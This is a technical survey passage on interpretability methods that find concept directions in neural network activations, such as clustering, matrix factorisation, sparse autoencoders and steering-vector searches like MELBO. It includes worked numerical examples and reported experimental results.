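Removing a direction can also damage other concepts. A concept direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the removed direction loses 36 per cent of its squared length. Removing d independent directions from a d-dimensional space leaves nothing, although superposition may allow the layer to represent many more than d concepts.

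A less drastic version for SAE training subtracts from each activation only what the SAE has already reconstructed, then trains unused directions on the remainder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the directions in a large SAE can end up unused. Combining this method with a better starting point reduced the share to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million directions, trained on activations from GPT-4. But a direction counts as used if it responds to anything, so the additional directions may not represent rare concepts.

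## What do clustering and factorisation find instead?

Clustering and factorisation compute a whole set of directions from a large collection of unlabelled activations. Both find patterns that recur across inputs, so they give directions in which the data lie. Random sampling gives only one direction at a time, and even a direction sampled to follow the data usually mixes many concepts.

### Clustering pieces of photographs

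Ghorbani and colleagues call their clustering method Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). In TCAV, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as photographs of striped objects. ACE assembles the examples automatically by grouping image patches that have similar activations. They applied it to Inception-V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using these steps for each class.

1. Cut 50 training photographs of the class into patches of neighbouring, similar-looking pixels. Do this three times per photograph, with 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture objects, their parts and their textures.
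2. Resize each patch to fit the network's input and fill the space around it with grey.
3. Run the patches through the network and record their activations at one late layer.
4. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each activation to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats.
5. Keep the 40 patches nearest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs.
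6. Train a CAV to separate each cluster's patches from random images, and compute its TCAV score for the class.

The three cuts give 145 patches per photograph, or 7,250 per class, and step 5 keeps at most 1,000 of them. A person then only has to look at and name the remaining clusters.

People found the clusters easy to recognise. In one test, 30 participants picked the odd one out of six images. They were right 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent of the time with hand-labelled concepts from Broden. In a second test, they tried to tell four patches of one concept from four random patches of the same class, and 95.6 per cent of their answers were right. They also described each concept in one word, and on average 56 per cent of them chose the most common word or a synonym.

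Step 5 produces some of this agreement, because it keeps only the patches that the network represents most similarly. The tests also provide little evidence about the CAV, since participants saw the patches in the cluster but not the other inputs that lie along the CAV.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested separately whether the concepts affect the network's classifications. When they removed the five highest-scoring concepts from photographs that the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80 per cent of the photographs. They also pasted patches of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, the network assigned more than 80 per cent of these collages to the right class, so the patches evidently contain much of the information needed to recognise those classes.

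The TCAV scores are harder to interpret because every patch comes from the class under study. A CAV that separates a cluster from random images may therefore partly point towards the class in general. A patch of zebra stripes might then get a higher score than equally clear stripes from a shirt.

### What ACE leaves out

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) lists several weaknesses of ACE. The grey filling can distort the activations, since the network did not see such images in training. Dropping outliers may discard information that the network uses. Each patch can belong to only one cluster, so a patch with red stripes cannot count as an example of both "red" and "striped".

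In the earlier example of striped and red things, k-means with four centres would find all four clusters. But each centre would lie on a diagonal, as the centred activations did, so none would point along either concept direction.

Step 5 also deliberately removes rare concepts. If only one photograph of a police van shows grass, the patches of grass may form a tight cluster, but ACE drops that cluster because grass is not typical of the class. This makes the results cleaner, but a user looking for an unusual reason behind an error might want to see the grass.

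Clusters can also duplicate one another. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether ACE should have merged them.

Good patches are harder to get outside everyday photography. *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (Janik, Dodd and colleagues, 2021) applies ACE to heart scans under the name D-TCAV (discovering and testing with concept activation vectors). The network outlines the two ventricles and the heart muscle in each slice of a scan. The scans came from 100 patients in five equal groups, four with different heart conditions and one healthy. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned concepts typical of each condition.

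Only about 10 per cent of the pixels belonged to the heart, so the researchers first cropped the images using outlines drawn by experts. They cut each cropped image into up to five patches and sorted the patches' activations into 65 clusters. Selection rules adapted from ACE accepted 18 clusters, but only 8 of these had statistically significant TCAV scores, compared with 25 of the 47 rejected clusters. The rules were therefore no better than chance at picking significant clusters. Such rules can still remove spurious clusters, for example one with patches from a single patient. The significance test was also lenient, since at the 5 per cent level it would pass about 3 of 65 meaningless clusters for each patient group.

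The scores hardly distinguished the conditions. For a typical cluster, the highest and lowest scores across the patient groups differed by only 3.4 percentage points. Janik and colleagues conclude that the clusters represent anatomy more than disease. This makes sense because the network was trained to outline parts of the heart and was never given patients' diagnoses.

### Clustering the tokens of a language model

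A language model has a separate activation for every token, so there is no need to cut up the input or resize the pieces. However, the number of activations makes clustering difficult. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, has to compare every pair of tokens. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, found that this method needed 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets.

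Their alternative uses vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest one from a fixed list, the codebook. A small network called the encoder turns an activation h into a new vector e. The method replaces e with the nearest codebook vector c, and a second small network, the decoder, uses c to produce an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖e − c‖².

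The first term rewards codes that preserve information about h, and the second keeps e close to its code. Each codebook vector moves towards the average of the vectors assigned to it, so the method resembles k-means in a space that the encoder has transformed. After training, each code's concept vector is the average of the encoded activations assigned to that code.

The codebook vectors start far apart instead of concentrated in dense regions, and training moves unused ones to tokens with large errors. Both steps should help unusual tokens get their own codes. On news articles, the method found separate concepts for baseball players and football clubs, among others.

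To test whether the concepts matter, Yu and colleagues removed a concept's direction from the activation that determines a prediction and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The new method had the largest effect in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset in their main results. For toxic comments in a Llama model, the change was 0.123, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for k-means. In RoBERTa, an older language model, the three methods were never more than 0.02 apart, and the new method had the smallest effect on toxic comments.

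The test may exaggerate the effect of every method because the concept vectors are averages that still include the overall mean. If the activations lie in a narrow cone, all the vectors share a large component, and removing it could change the network's confidence regardless of the concept.

The new method's clearest advantage is that it uses less memory. With 500,000 tokens, it needed 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 17.5 for k-means, although it was slower, taking nine minutes rather than seven. But it processes the tokens in small batches, and a version of k-means that did the same would probably close much of the memory gap.

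### Writing each activation as a sum

Factorisation allows an activation to contain several concepts at once. Let A be a table with one row for each of n activations and one column for each of p dimensions. Factorisation approximates it as

A ≈ UW,

where each of the r rows of W is a direction and U contains the weights. Activation i is then approximately uᵢ₁w₁ + uᵢ₂w₂ + … + uᵢᵣwᵣ. Clustering is a special case, as Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Each activation then has a weight of 1 for its own cluster and 0 for all the others, and the rows of W are the cluster centres.

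Infinitely many sets of directions fit equally well, because for any invertible matrix M, the product of UM and M⁻¹W is also UW. The constraints on U and W determine which set a method returns.

| Constraint | Method | What a concept is |
|---|---|---|
| A single 1 in each row of U, otherwise zeros | k-means | A cluster centre |
| Perpendicular rows of W | Singular value decomposition (SVD) | An axis along which activations are large or vary a lot |
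| No negative numbers in U or W | Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | A part that adds to other parts |
| Rows of W in groups, one group per concept | Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) | A subspace |
| Perpendicular rows of W and few strong responses per activation | Interpretable basis extraction | One axis of a rotated feature space |
| Few non-zero weights per activation | Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | One of many directions that need not be perpendicular |

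Suppose a photograph of eyes has the activation (2, 1, 0), a photograph of a mouth has (0, 1, 2), and a photograph of a whole face has their sum, (2, 2, 2). NMF usually alternates between finding the best non-negative weights for the current directions and finding the best non-negative directions for those weights.

We can start with the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The best weights are (2, 0) for the eyes, (0, 2) for the mouth and (2, 2) for the face. With these weights, the best directions are w₁ = (1, 0.5, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0.5, 1). They reproduce all three activations exactly, so the algorithm stops. The eyes are 2w₁, the mouth is 2w₂, and the face is 2w₁ + 2w₂.

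SVD also reproduces the three activations exactly, but its directions are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), before scaling to length one. The eyes are the sum of these two vectors, the mouth is the first minus the second, and the face is twice the first. The second direction contrasts eyes with mouths, and neither direction represents a part of the face. K-means with two clusters would have to group the face with either the eyes or the mouth.

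NMF finds the parts here because one photograph has no mouth and another has no eyes. If the first two activations were (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3), each would contain some of both parts. NMF could then return these two mixtures as its directions, since adding half of each gives (2, 2, 2). Fel and colleagues note that the solution is generally not unique and that the alternating procedure only reaches a local minimum, so the starting point can affect the result.

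Both SVD and NMF minimise the total squared error over all activations. They therefore favour strong, common concepts, just as covariance-matched draws do.

### Perpendicular directions, then clusters

SVD is quick to compute and has a single best solution unless two directions explain the data equally well. But the directions it finds are always perpendicular, while concepts need not be, and with superposition most of them cannot be. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses SVD only as a starting point.

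One method first finds directions in the activations of a whole dataset. It then ranks these directions for each class. To do this, it multiplies each input's position along a direction by the input's sensitivity to that direction, averages the products over the class, and compares the average with those of other classes. Finally, it takes the inputs that lie furthest along each highly ranked direction and clusters their activations. The average activation of each cluster with enough images is a concept vector.

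For police vans in Inception-V3, the highest-ranked direction responded to tyres and police lettering but also to the chests of dogs. Clustering split it into one vector for the police logo and another for dog fur. It split another direction into separate vectors for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Separating the concepts this way means the new vectors are no longer perpendicular. At the layer examined, most SVD directions formed a single cluster and needed no splitting, while many individual units formed two or more.

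Thirty participants picked the odd one out of five images with 88 per cent accuracy. Graziani and colleagues also removed concepts by zeroing the weights of the units with the largest entries in the concept vector, 204 out of 2,048 for the class "lionfish". Removing five concepts per class reduced accuracy on validation photographs from 76.2 to 67.6 per cent, whereas zeroing random weights reduced it only to 73.4 per cent. This comparison favours the concepts because the concept vectors are average activations, so their largest entries belong to highly active units. Zeroing randomly chosen units that were equally active would have been a stricter control.

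### Non-negative parts

Zhang and colleagues replaced ACE's clustering with NMF in a method called Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE). ICE uses the activation at each position in the grid, so it needs no patches or grey filling. NMF requires non-negative activations, which ReLU ensures.

The method is invertible because multiplying U by W gives approximate activations. We can run these through the rest of the network to check how often the approximation changes the prediction. ACE does not allow this check because it discards many patches and keeps only the cluster membership of the rest. If only averaging over positions and a linear layer follow the cut, each concept's effect on a class score is the same for every input and equals the dot product of the concept's direction with the class's weight vector.

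Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, k-means and PCA on up to 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. They then tested the concepts on 157 people. Each person saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Network and photographs | NMF | k-means | PCA |
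|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but it beat k-means significantly only with Inception-V3. PCA's directions preserved the predictions best but were the hardest to recognise. The display may have put PCA at a disadvantage, because participants saw only the images with the highest scores. Those images show only one end of a PCA direction, even when the direction contrasts two things, as one did with eyes and mouths.

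Fel and colleagues introduced another NMF method, Concept Recursive Activation Factorization (CRAFT). ICE's factorisation uses the same directions at every position, so it does not by itself separate grass at the top of an image from grass at the bottom, although Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for finding such localised concepts. CRAFT cuts rectangular crops from each image, resizes them and averages each crop's activations over all positions. Many networks are trained on resized crops, so this should distort the activations less than ACE's grey filling.

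When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT can split it into sub-concepts. It takes the 10 per cent of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. This can help because late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to a class. Participants shown a crop with a concept and one of its sub-concepts judged the sub-concept the better match about three-quarters of the time.

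CRAFT also scores concepts differently from TCAV. It multiplies the weight of every concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, runs the altered activations through the rest of the network, and measures how much the output Y varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The index for concept i is the share of the variation in the output that involves that concept, alone or in combination with others. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the first concept has an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the coefficient. TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1, since both always raise the output.

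Concepts that people can recognise do not always help them understand the network. Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's output on new images. A score of 1 means the explanations help no more than seeing the images and predictions alone. For a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, ACE 1.15 and the best heatmap method 1.34. For leaves, the scores were 1.15, 1.05 and 1.13, in the same order. For two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78, so people predicted less accurately with either explanation than without one.

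### Making the factorisation preserve predictions

NMF penalises errors of the same size equally, even though some affect the network's prediction more than others. A small error along a direction that matters to the class can change the prediction, while a large error along an irrelevant direction has no effect. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took photographs that a network had classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's approximations. For the class "train", only 40 per cent of the predictions remained correct.

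Their method, Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction (FACE), adds a penalty for changed predictions and minimises

½ ‖A − UW‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UW)),

where h turns activations into class probabilities, KL is the KL divergence, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The table compares FACE with CRAFT on ImageNet, on COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and on CelebA (faces). The deletion score is higher when accuracy falls faster as the most important concepts are removed.

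| Photographs and network | KL divergence, CRAFT | KL divergence, FACE | Deletion score, CRAFT | Deletion score, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.400 | 0.221 | 0.646 | 0.882 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.793 | 0.296 | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
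| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.592 | 0.649 |

FACE reduced the KL divergence by 8 to 86 per cent compared with CRAFT. Some reduction was expected, because FACE minimises this quantity and CRAFT doesn't. The deletion scores, which are more independent evidence, rose a lot on ImageNet and COCO but only slightly on CelebA.

Bhusal and colleagues also prove that the absolute changes in the class probabilities add up to at most √(2 · KL), so a small KL divergence limits how far the predictions can change. At the average KL divergence of 0.220 for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the limit is about 0.66 out of a possible 2, which still allows large changes.

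Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand the new concepts. For a class of grey-haired people, CRAFT highlighted the hair and FACE highlighted facial features. They take this as a sign that the network relies on faces, which may be true, but a concept that preserves predictions could also be a mixture that nobody can name. On ImageNet and COCO, setting the penalty's strength, λ, to 1,000 or more made the concepts less faithful.

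### Subspaces and rotations

A single direction may be too narrow for some concepts. If a network arranges red, yellow, green and blue around a circle, representing hue requires the whole plane containing the circle. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD; Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore treats each concept as a subspace. It approximates each activation as a combination of a few others. Activations in the same subspace tend to appear in one another's combinations, so the method can group them and then apply PCA to find the main directions in each group.

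At the last layer before a linear output, MCD can split a class score exactly into contributions from the subspaces and a remainder. The remainder is the part of the score that the discovered concepts leave unexplained. Measuring it addresses Yeh and colleagues' complaint that TCAV provides no way to check whether the tested concepts are sufficient. However, a subspace is harder to name than a direction because it doesn't give a single order in which to sort the inputs.

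Unsupervised interpretable basis extraction, which Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas proposed in 2023, keeps single, perpendicular directions but rotates them. Bau and colleagues had found that a random rotation of the axes removed most of the concept detectors. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead look for a rotation that produces more of them. They project the activation at each image position onto the rotated axes, apply a threshold, and adjust the rotation until as few axes as possible respond at each position. They assume that a patch of sky, for example, should activate an axis for sky and few others. The method cannot find more directions than the feature space has dimensions.

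### More directions than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that limit. It has m directions d₁, …, dₘ of length one, and m can be many times the number of dimensions. For each activation z, the encoder computes a weight for every direction,

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · z + cⱼ),

and the decoder adds up the weighted directions to get the reconstruction ẑ = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ. Training adjusts eⱼ, cⱼ, dⱼ and b to minimise the average of

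‖z − ẑ‖² + λ (f₁ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could double every direction, halve every weight and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

Without the penalty in the second term, having more directions than dimensions would be pointless, because any p independent directions can already reproduce every activation in p dimensions. The penalty makes a larger set useful by favouring directions that describe each activation with little total weight.

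Three concepts could have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). An input containing only the second concept, with weight 2, has the activation 2d₂. Because the three directions add up to zero, d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃ gives the same activation, but its weights add up to 5 instead of 2, so the penalty favours the description with one concept. A simple encoder with eⱼ = dⱼ and cⱼ = 0 can produce this description. The dot products of the activation with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the weights 0, 2 and 0.

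Two dimensions are enough for three concepts here because only one is active at a time. If the second and third are both active with weight 1, the activation is (−1, 0), and the encoder gives each a weight of 0.5, so the SAE recovers only half of the activation. SAEs, like superposition, work best when each concept is rarely active.

The penalty also makes the weights too small. If one concept is active with strength 2, a weight of f gives a loss of (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2 rather than 2. Some later SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest weights. A low loss does not show that the directions stand for concepts, or that a second training run would find the same ones.

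Yu and colleagues compared their codebook with a pretrained SAE on a Qwen language model. Removing a codebook concept changed the model's confidence by 0.444 on news articles, 0.296 on film reviews and 0.304 on toxic comments, compared with 0.338, 0.058 and 0.093 for the SAE. But they assigned each token only to its strongest SAE direction, then removed the average activation of the tokens assigned to that direction instead of the direction itself. They had also trained the codebook on texts from each task. They call the comparison complementary, and it provides little evidence of how well the SAE's own directions would perform.

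### What the user still chooses

These methods don't need examples of a concept, but most of them need a set of inputs from one class, and the choice of inputs affects what they find. Fel and colleagues use the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies. One network had classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and they used CRAFT to trace this to concepts resembling dirt and ski trousers, which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow. The choice of comparison classes can also affect which concepts are most important. When Graziani and colleagues compared only footballs and rugby balls, the most important concept for rugby balls was their shape, and for footballs it was the pattern on the surface.

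The layer affects what kind of concept a search finds, because early layers represent mostly colours and textures, and later ones objects and their parts. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of Inception-V3 before choosing a late one. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that runs ACE, by default uses the layer mixed4c and sorts the patches into 10 clusters instead of 25. Users can change the layer and the number of clusters, photographs and patches.

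No method determines the right number of concepts. Janik and colleagues chose 65 by plotting the average distance to the cluster centres and finding the point where adding clusters stopped reducing it much. Bhusal and colleagues use 25 because their faithfulness scores improve little beyond that. Neither rule measures whether a person would recognise that many concepts, and with too many, one concept may split into near-duplicates, like ACE's three ocean concepts.

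For images, the user also has to decide how to divide each one. Janik and colleagues settled on five patches per scan after manual adjustments, and Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning the division for each class, because a city scene may contain more concepts than a landscape. An SAE for a language model doesn't require the user to pick a class or divide images, but the user still chooses the layer, the number of directions, the strength of the penalty and the text used to produce the activations.

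## Can directions be found by searching for their effect on the network?

A search can start with one direction and adjust it until a step along it has the desired effect, rather than drawing many directions and keeping a few. Janik and Sankaran's variance score doesn't require such a search, because the direction that maximizes it is an eigenvector and can be computed directly. But the score relies on gradients, which describe the network's response only to very small steps. Over longer steps, the response is no longer proportional to the step, and there is usually no formula for the best direction.

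### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, searched the input space of image generators. The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a vector z of random numbers into a picture. Adding a fixed vector to z changes the picture, sometimes in a way that is easy to name, such as zooming in. Adding a randomly chosen vector usually changes several things at once.

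Their method learns K directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, by repeating these steps.

1. Draw a random z and generate a picture from it.
2. Pick one of the directions, a_k, and a step ε between −6 and 6, and generate a second picture from z + εa_k.
3. Give both pictures to the reconstructor, which estimates k and ε.
4. Adjust the reconstructor and the directions to reduce −log q_k + 0.25 |ε − ε̂|, where q_k is the probability that the reconstructor gave to the right direction and ε̂ is its estimate of the step.

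The generator stays fixed. If two directions both make a handwritten digit thicker and more slanted, the reconstructor will confuse them. The loss falls if one direction comes to control thickness and the other slant.

Some directions are easy to recognise but useless. A very long vector outweighs z when added to it, so every z gives nearly the same picture. Voynov and Babenko prevent this by giving every direction a length of one. A direction of normal length can also turn every picture into the same one, but the reconstructor then can't estimate the step, so the second term of the loss penalises it. When they gave that term too much weight, most directions had the same effect, such as zooming.

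Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged the directions. A direction counted as interpretable if it had a consistent effect on different pictures and changed a single, easily understood thing. The table shows the share of positive judgements.

| Pictures | Learned directions | Random directions | Single coordinates of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 47% | 6% | 0% |
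| Anime faces | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Celebrity faces | 30% | 29% | 22% |
| ImageNet | 69% | 19% | 66% |

The learned directions were much easier to interpret than random ones on three of the four datasets. On celebrity faces they were no easier, although the reconstructor identified 90 per cent of them, compared with 60 per cent of the random ones. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022), which applies the method to medical images, argues that directions are likely to be interpretable if the reconstructor can tell them apart, but the celebrity faces are a counterexample. The reconstructor can easily recognise a direction that changes age, hair and background together, as long as no other direction changes the same mixture.

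Learning more directions at once makes such mixtures harder to tell apart. On ImageNet, the share of positive judgements rose from 30 per cent with 15 directions to 69 per cent with 120, although large sets often contained duplicates.

The search also found a direction that no one had specified, which turns the background white and leaves the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to make training data for a network that finds the main object in a photograph, and the results were competitive with methods that used the same amount of labelling. By contrast, most of the interpretable random directions for ImageNet only changed the zoom.

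### The largest change in a later layer

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, look for directions with a large effect inside a language model. Their method, known as MELBO, adds a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer and measures how much the activations change at a later one. By default, the early layer is the eighth and the later one is eight layers before the end. In its simplest form, the search maximises

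Σᵢ Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R,

where Zᵢₜ(θ) is the later activation at token t of prompt i after adding θ. Other versions use higher powers to concentrate the change on a few tokens.

The search starts from a random vector and follows the gradient uphill, keeping the vector's length at R. It may stop at a local maximum, so different starting points can give different directions. To avoid finding the same direction twice, Mack and Turner can require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

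The choice of R affects which direction the search selects. Suppose a step of length r changes the later layer by 2r along one direction and by r³ along another. At R = 1 the changes are 2 and 1, so the search selects the first direction. At R = 2 they are 4 and 8, so it selects the second. A gradient taken at zero would miss the second direction, because r³ has zero slope there.

For most prompts, Mack and Turner found an intermediate vector length that gave varied but fluent text, though they had feared that short vectors would do nothing and long ones would produce gibberish. Random vectors of that intermediate length usually just reworded the model's normal answer, if they changed it at all.

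Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on one prompt for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Most only reworded the answer, but they discuss four that did more. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a week-long replication on a small Llama model, trained 128 vectors and found "several" that seemed to match real features. In both cases the researchers judged the text themselves, so these counts only roughly show how often the method finds something a person can name.

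Vectors that are required to be perpendicular can still have similar effects. In the discussion under Mack and Turner's post, a follow-up check found that two of the 32 vectors changed the later layer in similar ways, with a cosine of 0.52 between the changes. The average over all pairs was 0.25. In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024), Goldman-Wetzler and Turner started with a MELBO vector that made a model write code and found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors with very similar effects. A direction's large effect on code-writing therefore doesn't show that it is the model's direction for code.

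For a very short step θ, the change in the later layer is approximately Jθ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activations with respect to the earlier ones. The best direction for MELBO is then the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ, also called the top right singular vector of J.

It is unclear how much the longer steps add. In an early test on one prompt, reported in the discussion under the post, the leading eigenvectors produced nothing interesting at any length tried. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, compared the two methods more thoroughly, using seven sets of test questions on Qwen3-14B. The singular vectors closely matched MELBO's effect on the scores of possible next tokens, and MELBO did slightly better on generated text. Finding the singular vectors took only about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.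 But these tests measure how well a vector steers the model, not whether it stands for a single concept.

MELBO's successor, presented by Mack and Turner in *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), also models what each direction does to the later layer. It approximates the change as

Δ(θ) ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ σ(vⱼ · θ) uⱼ,

so a step along the input direction vⱼ causes a change along the output direction uⱼ. If σ(x) = x, the whole sum is just one matrix, which has the same ambiguity as a factorisation. The singular vectors resolve it by assuming that the directions are perpendicular. With a curved function such as σ(x) = x², the data can sometimes determine directions that are not perpendicular. An exponential function, whose training objective is approximately the same as MELBO's, gave the directions that worked best on new prompts. This version learned 512 directions from one prompt in about 30 seconds.

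### One direction to read a concept, another to write it

A direction that changes the network's output in the right way may be a poor detector of the concept, and vice versa. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) therefore look for two directions per concept: an encoding direction s, along which the network encodes the concept in the activation, and a decoding direction w, used to read it back out.

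The two directions differ when something else in the activation overlaps with the concept. Suppose an activation is αs + βd, where α is the strength of the concept and β is the strength of an unrelated distractor. If s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), the activation is (α + β, β). Its dot product with s is α + β, which mixes the concept with the distractor. Its dot product with w = (1, −1) is α, which measures the concept correctly even though w points 45 degrees away from s. But w is the wrong direction to move along, because w = 2s − d, so a step along it adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the distractor.

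The difference between decoding and encoding directions also matters for CAVs. A classifier trained to separate striped from unstriped photographs learns a decoding direction, but the sensitivity S is computed as if the network added stripes along that direction. The difference between the mean activations of the two groups is closer to an encoding direction, as long as the distractors are equally common in both.

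Once w is known, s follows from

s = cov(z, w · z) / var(w · z),

where z is the activation of one image patch. In the example, w · z = α, and the distractor is independent of α, so the formula gives (1, 0). Doumanoglou and colleagues use only patches in which the detector finds the concept. Otherwise the formula would pick up the fact that patches showing a car rarely show a tree, and "car" would partly become "not tree".

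To find w without labels, the method trains a set of detectors so that only a few respond to each patch. It also shifts each image's activations to a point where every detector's output is neutral, and trains the detectors to make the network's class prediction there as uncertain as possible. If the detectors have found the concepts that the network uses, removing all evidence about them should leave the network with no basis for predicting a class. One version (EDDP-U) moves the activations to the nearest neutral point, and the other (EDDP-C) moves them only along the encoding directions.

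The method recovered the true encoding directions almost perfectly on artificial data with three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions. In real networks the true directions are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the detectors with the labels in Broden, which they had not used in training. The table gives results for 448 directions in ResNet18, a network trained to recognise places. Precision is the share of a detector's flagged patches that show its concept. Influence runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when steps along a direction consistently raise, or consistently lower, class probabilities.

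| Method | Precision | Patches with at least one concept | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDDP-U | 83% | 86% | 0.59 |
| EDDP-C | 82% | 86% | 0.61 |
| NMF | 67% | 51% | 0.69 |
| PCA | 25% | 75% | 0.73 |

The most interpretable directions had the least influence here. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction which mixes several concepts affects many classes, whereas a direction for one concept may affect only a few. The score is an average over all classes, so it favours mixtures. In EfficientNet and Inception-v3, by contrast, every method scored between 0.93 and 0.95, and in VGG16 the new directions had slightly more influence than the others. Still, a search that maximised only this score on ResNet18 would have favoured PCA's directions, whose detectors were wrong about three-quarters of the time.

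### Are single directions special?

A direction with a large effect could be a mixture of several directions that the network uses separately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim propose a test for this. Features in superposition interfere with one another, so a network that computes with them should suppress weak signals and respond to strong ones. A step along one feature direction should then have more effect than a step of the same length split between two of them.

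They take an activation a and rotate it by an angle α towards a perpendicular direction d of length one, without changing its length:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d.

In the main experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do this at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, using 30 short pieces of web text, and measure the median change at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations have little effect, but beyond some angle the later layers respond strongly. They record the angle at which the response reaches a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the maximum response along the less responsive direction.

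They then repeat this for mixtures cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂. If the single directions reach the threshold at angles α₁ and α₂, they look for the exponent p that best fits

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1,

where α is the angle at which the mixture reaches it. This equation describes a superellipse. In these coordinates it is a circle when p = 2, and it bulges towards a square as p grows.

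For example, suppose both single directions reach the threshold at 30 degrees, where the sine is 0.5. In an even mixture, cos φ and sin φ are both 0.707, so the equation becomes 2 × (1.414 sin α)ᵖ = 1. With p = 2, the mixture also reaches the threshold at 30 degrees, so the single directions don't stand out from it. The angle rises to 31.5 degrees with p = 2.3 and to 34.1 degrees with p = 3. As p grows without limit, the angle approaches 45 degrees, where the share of the step along each single direction is 0.5, the amount that direction would need to reach the threshold on its own.

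Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted p to hundreds of pairs. The directions from contrasting prompts are average differences between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They cover 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The last column uses the median p in the equation to show how much larger the sine of the angle must be for an even mixture than for equally sensitive single directions.

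| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra rotation for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Uniform draws | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
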